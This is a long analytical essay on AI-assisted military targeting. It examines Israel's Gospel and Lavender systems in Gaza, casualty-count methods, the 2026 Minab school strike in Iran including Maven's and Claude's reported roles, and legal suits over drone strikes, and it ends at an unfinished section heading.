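On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. In earlier wars, the officers said, the only militants the army bombed in their homes were senior commanders, and an analyst had to establish each man's rank, his address and whether he was home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. That meant finding tens of thousands of people, most of them junior men whom Israel had not tracked.

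The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) proposes buildings to strike, including homes it has linked to a suspected militant. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI-based system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, while the army used to produce 50 a year. The military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, about 430 a day. One officer from the division that prepared targets said the division judged its staff by how many they produced. According to five sources, each file on a home gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. An order of "Collateral Damage 5" authorized strikes on every target whose file gave a figure of five or less.

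The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it then searched the population for people with similar characteristics. The head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine of this kind in a book he published under a pseudonym in 2021. His examples of suspicious characteristics included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

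The number of people the system marked depended on the cut-off score officers chose. A senior officer called B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. On days when targets ran short, officers lowered the cut-off, and the system then sometimes marked police and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a targeted man came home. For junior targets, the army used unguided bombs, which usually destroyed the whole house.

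The sources also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. One put the limit for a strike on a junior militant at 20 and another at 15. B. said it fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For senior commanders, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

The accounts conflict about when the mass bombing of junior men took place. An officer called E. said it lasted only the first week or two. Another source said that some weeks later, when ground troops were already in Gaza, the lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior men's homes took place before the army let officers rely on Lavender without checks.

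### Ten per cent of 37,000

Applying the reported error rate to the peak list gives

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

people marked as militants who were not. The calculation assumes that the error rate in the sample held for the whole list. A sample of 300 names would leave a margin of roughly three percentage points either way, so the number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

A lower cut-off would matter more. Suppose that the army tested the system when it marked 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly. If officers then added 17,000 people with lower scores, and 30 per cent of those were wrong, the total would be

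0.10 × 20,000 + 0.30 × 17,000 = 7,100

or 19 per cent of the list. Nobody outside the military knows which cut-off the sample tested.

The result also depends on what counted as an error. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

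These figures are not death tolls, because the army did not attack everyone it marked. The system's errors also account for fewer civilian deaths than the debate suggests. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the marked man and three civilians in his house. If the system was wrong about ten of the men, 310 of the 400 dead are civilians. A perfect list would have prevented ten of the strikes and 40 of the civilian deaths. The other 270 would result from the decision to bomb men at home with their families.

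### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects these claims. In its April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the IDF said it had no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

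A longer explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the expected civilian harm from that particular attack and decides whether to strike. Under the rules, analysts may not rely solely on either tool, and the IDF says that both tools make mistakes less likely.

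By both accounts, a person approves each strike, so these are AI decision-support systems. The dispute is mostly about what that person did before approving it. Both accounts could be largely accurate, because the IDF describes its rules while the officers describe a few months of practice under great pressure. They conflict more directly on fixed casualty limits, because the IDF says it does not assess acceptable casualties by category.

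The claim that Israel has no software for predicting who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021, and stressed that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, so the denial might be literally true of Lavender while omitting another program.

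The gap is narrower for the Gospel. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said the military used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' testimony has some marks of reliability, since they were not uniformly hostile to the software. B. trusted it over a soldier who had just lost a friend, and another source defended accepting its errors for junior targets. But there is little separate confirmation. The Guardian published a similar story at the same time, but Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the paper. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF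 opens its systems. The IDF could start with its approval logs, which would show whether 20 seconds was typical if they record when each officer opened and approved a file.

### How Gaza counts its dead

Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration, publishes a list of the dead by name. Iraq Body Count's *Gaza's victim details and victim deniers* describes how officials and medics compile it with help from local journalists and the victims' families, friends and neighbours. Families can report deaths themselves. According to Tech for Palestine, a group that publishes the data, early versions marked which names came from the public and which from official records, but the ministry later dropped that column. The change made the list harder to audit.

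The ministry's records are still unusually detailed for a war. Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, obtained a list with 68,844 entries up to October 2025, covering 96 per cent of the ministry's toll. The entries give full names, fathers' and grandfathers' names, dates of birth and identity numbers, according to Jews for Justice for Palestinians' reprint of the article, *The IDF admits killing 70,000 Palestinians in Gaza*.

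Airwars checked the ministry's first list, of about 7,000 names, against names that it had collected from public posts about the opening weeks of the war. Palestina Komitee's *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war*, a reposted news report, gives the result. Of Airwars' 2,993 names, 2,236 were on the ministry's list, about 75 per cent. If the people named in public posts were typical of the dead, the list had captured about three-quarters of all deaths, and the real total was roughly

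7,000 / 0.747 ≈ 9,400

Spelling differences would make this estimate too high, because some names on both lists would not match. It would be too low if large or well-known families were more likely to appear on both.

The match rate was lower in a later study, which Airwars quotes. Of 3,190 names drawn from social media posts over a longer period, 1,721 (54 per cent) were on the ministry's list. The ministry's counting system had partly collapsed by mid-November 2023, which may explain some of the drop. These checks mostly test whether the ministry missed people, and are less useful for detecting whether it added people who had not died in the war.

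*Questionable Counting*, by the British think tank Henry Jackson Society, criticises the Gaza health ministry's death list for including natural deaths and deaths from before the war, and says the list very probably includes fighters. The inclusion of fighters is not a new finding, because the ministry does not separate them from civilians. According to Common Dreams' *Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry’s Official Palestinian Death Count*, one Israeli expert put the discrepancies at about 1 per cent after Haaretz analysed the list in 2026. Undercounting looks like the bigger problem. L'Orient Today reported that researchers estimated about 75,200 violent deaths by January 2025, well above the ministry's count.

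Reuters (2026) reported that Israeli media, citing senior officers, said in January 2026 that the military had accepted a death toll of around 70,000. A military spokesman denied this, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026). By 28 November 2026 the toll had reached 74,790 (Qatar News Agency, *Death Toll from Israeli Aggression Against Gaza Rises to 74,790*, 2026), including more than 1,700 people killed since the ceasefire of October 2025.

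### The civilian share of the dead

Since the ministry does not identify fighters, an estimate of the civilian share needs another source. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian from August 2025, used a classified database from Israeli military intelligence. It held 47,653 names of people whom the army considered active in the two groups' military wings. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, with 7,330 deaths certain and 1,570 probable. The ministry's toll was then 53,000. If every dead fighter is in that toll, the civilian share is

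1 − 8,900 / 53,000 = 0.83

Israeli officials had claimed far more dead fighters. The table applies the same calculation to other figures.

| Fighters killed | Where the figure comes from | Civilian share of 53,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths only | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 23,000 | Military sources quoted by an Israeli think tank, June 2025 | 57% |
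| 26,500 | Number needed for the one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024 | 50% |

The sources thought 8,900 was too low. The database leaves out fighters whom the army could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group, so the true civilian share of the 53,000 may well be below 83 per cent. But the share could also be higher, because some of the fighters the army counted may lie in collapsed tunnels and be missing from the ministry's toll, and because the toll probably misses many civilians.

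The larger figures are hard to trust because, according to intelligence sources, they probably relied on field commanders, who often reported dead civilians as militants. One battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer there testified that all but two were unarmed.

The military confirmed that the database existed, and its first reply to +972 and Local Call did not dispute the numbers. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" and called the figures incorrect, without providing corrected ones. The journalists had only totals, not the names or the intelligence behind each death, so they could not check the classifications.

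The civilian share covers every death in the war, including people shot by ground troops or killed in strikes that no software suggested, so it does not measure the effect of AI. According to the sources, the names in the database came from the armed groups' own documents. The army could test Lavender by comparing these names with the people the system marked, which would probably give a better estimate of its error rate than the original sample of several hundred. Neither the army nor the journalists have published such a comparison.

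### What testimony can do for one family

On 22 October 2023 an air strike on a house in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza, killed 21 members of the Alnaouq family, aged two to 75. Ahmed Alnaouq, who lives in Britain, lost his father, his brothers and sisters, and all their children. +972, whose reporter is a friend of his, says that none of the dead were militants. Nobody has tied the strike to the Gospel, Lavender or any other software.

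The officers' accounts suggest possible explanations. Lavender may have wrongly marked one of the men, perhaps because he had a phone that once belonged to a militant, which the sources called a known type of mistake. The army may have believed that a militant was staying there, or it may have been aiming at a tunnel underneath. The strike came at about the time the army approved unchecked use of Lavender's lists, but this is weak evidence that Lavender chose the target, because the same night's bombing could have included targets that analysts had chosen years before.

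Relatives can use the testimony to work out precisely which records to request. If the officers are right, the army had a file containing an estimate of how many civilians would die, which would be evidence of what the attackers knew beforehand. For a strike that began with Lavender, there should also be a record of the target's name and score, the cut-off in use that day and who approved the attack.

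The officers did identify some strikes. On 2 December 2023 Israel bombed part of Shuja'iya, a district of Gaza City. The military said it was targeting a Hamas battalion commander, Wisam Farhat. B. said his unit knew beforehand that more than 100 civilians would die. Amjad Al-Sheikh ran home from a supermarket and found 11 relatives dead. From B.'s account, he can now learn more about the strike than almost any family in Somalia or Yemen has learned about one.

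But no source said that software had found Farhat. Officers still took time to verify senior commanders, and they remembered individual attacks on them. They bombed thousands of junior men, and B. said they did not go through those targets one by one. So families can learn least from this testimony about the strikes on junior men, where Lavender probably mattered most. Leaks can concern a single attack, as they did after the Minab school strike in Iran, but usually only when the attack is already notorious.

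Outside investigators can sometimes narrow the possible explanations for a strike. On 10 October 2023 a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. Amnesty found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. That fits the officers' account of attacks on homes when the target was elsewhere. But the strike happened before the army approved unchecked use of Lavender, and AI is not known to have played a role.

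### Courts and inquiries

No court or official inquiry is known to have obtained the records of either program. The case most often mentioned alongside them is South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which Suchman, a scholar of military technology, discusses together with the reporting on the Gospel. Hearings opened in January 2024, and the case is still pending. Only states can bring claims there. The question is whether Israel committed genocide, so the software could matter as evidence of how Israel planned and ran the campaign, but the court will not decide whether a particular house was a lawful target.

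The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, mainly for depriving civilians of food and other essentials. The court's public summary of the warrants does not mention targeting software.

If a judge did obtain the files, they might make the conduct look better than it was. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (30 November 2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. A file could contain a named suspect, an approval and a casualty estimate within the limit even if the check took only 20 seconds.

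Independent legal scrutiny has continued without such records. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Any such finding must rest largely on the officers' descriptions, which the military disputes. Human Rights Watch says in *Gaza* that it sent the military detailed questions about its digital tools in May 2024 and received no answer. Even after its October 2026 update, the IDF's explanation gives no error rate for either tool, no figure for how long analysts spend on a target, and no information about any individual strike.

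## Iran, 2026: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children aged 13 or younger. American officials soon told reporters that the missiles were American, but the US government has never formally accepted responsibility.

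Iran had the capacity to investigate the strike site. Its authorities controlled the ruins, gathered missile fragments, identified remains by DNA and drew up a list of the dead. Investigators in Somalia or northern Yemen could do only some of this. However, Iran was no better able than they were to see the target file, because an enemy state held it. Weak capacity and lack of access to the attacker's records usually occur together, but at Minab only the second was an obstacle. A state with enough capacity can establish who died and whose weapon killed them, but it needs the attacker's records to learn why the attacker aimed at a school. Almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from American officials who talked to journalists.

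### The morning of the strike

The school stood inside the walled compound of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. It had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and found that some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families.

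The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am, and staff at the Minab school decided to phone parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that all schools were closing, but many families heard much later. Airwars (2026) records that the school called the mother of nine-year-old Sonar Salari at 11.08. Her husband, Hamid, reached the school at about 11.20, as a missile hit, and died with his daughter.

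A teacher who was in the yard said the first missile struck at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Another teacher, Nasim Neyestani, had begun calling parents herself, and 14 of her 22 pupils left in time. She took the other eight to the prayer room, which administrators thought was safer. A missile hit the room and killed all nine, but left her classroom mostly intact. An education ministry spokesman said three attacks had struck the school. AP could not establish the number of missiles.

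### Whose missile it was

President Trump blamed Iran. On 8 March the investigative group Bellingcat published the location of a video, released by an Iranian news agency, that shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Guard base in Minab. In the video, smoke is already rising from around the school. The footage shows that Tomahawks were landing in the compound that morning, but it does not show the missile that hit the school.

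Weapons experts at a joint project of Airwars and Armament Research Services also identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile. The Washington Post (2026) pointed out that only a handful of American allies own Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does. The fragments narrowed the list of suspects further than those at Saada in Yemen did, because Israel owned the type of bomb used there.

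Iranians collected the fragments, and someone could have carried a piece over from the base next door, but statements from the American side make this doubt about their origin much less important. Two officials told Reuters in the first week that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, and The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had reached that conclusion. In May CENTCOM's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the incident matched a US strike but would not accept responsibility.

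Trump said in June that he did not think "it was us". In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he also suggested, without evidence, that images of the fragments might be "AI generated", according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

Airwars still grades the incident "fair", because no American official has accepted the deaths on the record.

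### Why the death tolls differ

That evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that more people had probably died. The bodies were hard to count at first because the explosions had dismembered many victims. A member of the parliamentary health commission said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not initially be identified.

| Source | Date | Dead | Children among them |
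| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital doctors | 28 February | at least 108 | not given |
| Education ministry | 1 March | 149 students | 149 |
| State media | early March | 168 | reports differ |
| Officials quoted by The New York Times | March | at least 175 | not given |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156 | 120, and an unborn child |
| Airwars | October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

Some outlets added to the confusion by reporting that 168 children and 14 adults had died, which would make 182.

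The prosecutor's figure came after DNA testing and is more reliable than the earlier ones. It also went against the government's own messaging. Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", and its football team still wore "168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup that summer. His total and Airwars' minimum differ by only one, but they are made up differently. The prosecutor counted students, teachers, parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child:

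120 + 26 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 156

Airwars left out the unborn child and the driver, whose name it could not find, and counted three more children:

123 + 26 + 7 + 1 = 157

Airwars' victim list contains two pairs of boys whose names are almost identical in Persian. If each pair is one boy listed twice, Airwars' minimum toll falls to 155, which is also the prosecutor's total without the unborn child. The true toll is therefore probably very close to 155, although the names on the Airwars and prosecutor's lists do not all match.

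Iran had the means to count its dead, but it made independent checking difficult. It shut down the internet on the first day of the war and required foreign media to get approval. Families feared retribution for speaking out, and people in the area were reportedly detained for trying to contact foreign journalists.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The preliminary inquiry found that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The military's target database still classified the building as a naval facility.

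That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times, as reported in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

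The DIA had reason to pay the site little attention. The New York Times (2026) explained that the agency had focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, which Trump made a priority in this war.

Old images are only part of the explanation. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, someone examining the old imagery closely could have recognised a school. A web search might also have identified it, since the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business listing.

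In July, CNN reported another missed opportunity. Three sources said that the target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" at the start of the war. The warnings apparently concerned the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school. The New Arab adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. When analysts cannot recheck every target, such warnings protect civilians only if commanders are willing to forgo striking the unchecked ones.

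Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the Minab target.

### From "human error" to over-reliance on AI

Investigators looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame for the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that it was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably "human error in wartime" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

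A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further. His sources said the base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from lists compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search far more public information than analysts can. That is a good argument against the idea that a program mistook the school for a barracks. But much of his evidence concerns how the military normally selects targets, and his sources did not know whether anyone had requested a software check of this site.

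The account changed in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter strongly hostile to the administration, summarises the investigation. The review reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline overstates this finding by presenting AI as the only cause.

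Staff seem to have relied too heavily on Maven when checking targets. It had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. This is compatible with the March accounts, since people had entered the wrong label years earlier and their successors may have trusted the software to catch mistakes it was not checking for.

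The role of staff cuts is harder to judge. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that the cuts stopped the centre's work to update the no-strike lists. But he also said the lists were known to be out of date when he worked there. The wrong entry for Minab also went uncorrected during the years when the programme was growing. The cuts removed people who might have found the error, but nobody can say that they would have.

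### What Palantir and Anthropic have said

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying problems in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

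Palantir's denial would be stronger if the company had told military users plainly that Maven did not check the age or consistency of its sources. If its training or sales material implied that it did, Palantir would share some of the blame for the staff's mistaken trust. No training or sales material on this point appears to be public.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, was running inside Maven during the campaign, but accounts of its role differ widely. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. None of these accounts shows that Claude processed the Minab entry.

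Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His answer is plausible, since a supplier may not see how a military uses its model on classified networks, but it also suited the company. If Anthropic does not know, the answer has to come from the military's records.

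### What "AI caused it" could mean

People who argue about whether AI caused the strike are often making different claims. Each claim would need different evidence.

| Claim | What would have happened | Public evidence | Record that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong detection | Software examined an image and labelled the school as military | None | Detection log with image, label and confidence score |
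| Stale data passed on | Maven took the old label from the database and presented the building as a target | Reported, not confirmed | Source and date of the label in the target file |
| No time to check | Software helped to produce targets faster than staff could verify them | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours; warnings reportedly bypassed | Vetting logs showing who checked the site and for how long |

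A wrong detection is the least likely explanation, because the mistaken label was already in the database before the war. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports the claim that Maven adopted that label without verification. If so, the software was part of the causal chain, but planners reading the database on paper would have found the same label. To show that Maven made a difference, investigators would need evidence that it hid something a human planner would have noticed, such as the age of the entry. The reported warnings suggest otherwise, at least if the people using Maven could see them.

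Speed is a more serious charge. Suppose that one entry in 500 wrongly marks a civilian building as military. The expected number of mistakes is

100 × 1/500 = 0.2 for 100 targets

1,000 × 1/500 = 2 for 1,000 targets

Even if software halved the error rate, a force striking 1,000 targets with it would expect five times as many mistakes as a force striking 100 without it. The slower force would make fewer mistakes only if it struck fewer targets overall or used the extra time to check them. A slow campaign that eventually struck every target on the same uncorrected list would probably still have hit the Minab school.

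The pace of the first day mostly explains why no late check caught the mistake, but it cannot explain why nobody corrected the entry in the years before the war. The base was a fixed site, so planners could have searched for schools near it at any time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

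### The institution or the software

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), the legal scholar behind the "war torts" proposal, argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets is at fault, whether or not AI was part of it. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021. In both, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. The Pentagon then began building a programme to prevent such errors, but later scrapped most of it. Crootof argues that bad data probably led to the Minab strike, and that an institution that wanted to avoid it already had the tools to do so.

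She acknowledges that AI can spread an error faster and that a person who is supposed to check it may defer to it. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew believed it despite contrary data. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Both descriptions fit, because the crew's error was trusting a wrong label.

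One objection to Crootof is that the institution and the software cannot be fully separated. If CENTCOM's staff skipped a check because they thought Maven performed it, the design of the software affected what the institution did. But the military chose the software and decided how much to rely on it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. That supports Crootof's emphasis on the buyer. Blaming the software would also do little for the victims, because American military contractors are generally protected from product liability claims.

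Crootof's argument is weaker on the remedies that the law already provides. She says that neither international nor American law provides a remedy for accidental harm, and she wants new mechanisms to compensate victims. Human Rights Watch argues that the Minab strike was not a blameless accident, because the law required the military to do everything feasible to verify the target. If that is right, the United States already owes full reparation for breaking the law of war, even if no individual committed a crime. The reported warnings would matter because a commander who went ahead knowing that the data was old is harder to excuse than one who had no reason to doubt it. But a general warning may not be enough to show the awareness of risk that a war crimes conviction requires.

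### The unpublished findings

Cohen reported that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and that they indicated the United States had hit the school. By early July the military had not ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They linked it to an earlier DIA assessment that contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, after which the agency's director lost his job. A US official said instead that an independent investigation led from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the third stage.

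That investigation reached CENTCOM in April, and the command still had it in July. The official said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

Members of Congress have used most of the pressure available to them:

- In March more than 120 Democrats asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the use of AI in the campaign and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime.
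- In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
- On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
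- In September Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school.

According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the findings would stay private until after the 3 November elections. The findings were still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. Congress may eventually obtain them, but nothing obliges the Pentagon to show Iran or the families the target file behind them.

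A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, reached its conclusions without American records. In findings published on 17 September, it said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission also accused Iran's own government of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it is hard to dismiss as an advocate for Tehran.

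The mission concluded that the Tomahawk had been aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The finding rules out a missile that was aimed at the base and went astray, and it fits the account of a wrong entry in the database. It does not mean that the people who launched the missile knew children were inside. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone or order compensation.

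Nobody has reported an American payment to the families. The father of Nazanin Zahra Heydari, a pupil who survived with an eye injury, said her treatment had cost the family tens of millions of tomans and that the government had given them no help.

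## Courts and compensation: a Yemeni family's suits and the Hawija bombing

When a military pays nothing and the local government will not pursue the case, families can sue in another country. A Yemeni family did so in the United States and Germany after an American drone strike in 2012. Iraqis from the town of Hawija are suing the Netherlands over a Dutch air strike in 2015. Nobody has shown that AI contributed to either strike, but relatives suing over an AI-assisted one would face the same rules.

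### Four missiles in Khashamir

In August 2012 the bin Ali Jaber family gathered for a wedding in Khashamir, a village in Yemen. Salem, an imam, gave a sermon there that challenged al-Qaeda to justify its attacks on civilians, and five days later three young strangers came looking for him. He was afraid of them, so he brought his relative Waleed, one of the town's two policemen, to meet them that evening. Four missiles killed all five men. This account comes from the family's complaint, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had to treat as true at that stage of *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* (2017).

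The family says the strangers were the targets of a "signature strike", in which the attacker chooses unidentified people because metadata, such as records of calls and locations, shows a suspicious pattern of behaviour. The family argued that even if the three men were militants, the operators could have hit them earlier, while they waited alone in the countryside. Yemeni forces could also have arrested them, since there were checkpoints on both roads and an allied base within three kilometres.

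Yemen's government ordered a "condolence" payment worth about $55,000. Later a member of its National Security Bureau offered a relative $100,000 in US currency and said it came from the US government. He retracted the claim when Faisal bin Ali Jaber, who was leading the family's campaign, asked for it in writing. Faisal had lobbied officials in both countries for an acknowledgement. When he failed to get one, he sued on behalf of the dead men's estates, asking for a declaration that the killings were unlawful.

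### Why American courts refused

The family sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over breaches of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act, which covers extrajudicial killings. The government substituted itself for the officials named in the suit on all claims except those under the torture act. Such a substitution usually ends a claim for damages, because the United States is immune unless it consents to be sued, and its main consent statute excludes claims that arise abroad. The trial judge added that the torture act does not allow suits against American officials.

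The courts dismissed the case on a different ground, the political question doctrine, which bars judges from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1962 the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, such as the lack of a workable legal standard, and any one of them is enough.

The D.C. Circuit had already applied the doctrine to air strikes in *El-Shifa* (2010). The United States had bombed a factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and the owners said the factory made medicine. The court held that judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether an attack was wise or "mistaken and not justified".

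The bin Ali Jaber complaint alleged that the strike served no urgent military purpose, that the three men posed no imminent threat, and that the risk to civilians was excessive. Ruling on any of these points would have required a judge to decide whether the strike was justified, so the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in June 2017. The Supreme Court declined to take the case that November, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and no judge ever examined whether the strike was lawful.

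The main dispute was whether the legality of a killing is a political matter or an ordinary question of law. The family cited a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that judges could apply a statute about passports even though it touched on the status of Jerusalem. The D.C. Circuit answered that the passport case only required judges to interpret a statute, while this one required them to second-guess a decision to use force. Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, accepted that the ruling followed the circuit's precedents but argued that the court was wrong to refuse a claim under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

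Loeb has a good point, because the law of war does supply standards, and a Dutch court has since used them to judge a bombing. But the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution keeps judges out of such decisions even where review would be practical.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a second one criticising the result. She thought *El-Shifa* sensible for a rare, one-off attack but "wholly inadequate" for a programme that would repeat the same procedure hundreds or thousands of times. She called congressional oversight "a joke" and said there was "pitifully little" oversight inside the executive. She also listed the state secrets privilege among the barriers. Because it lets the government keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, a family that got past the political question doctrine might still never see the target file.

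### The German suit over Ramstein

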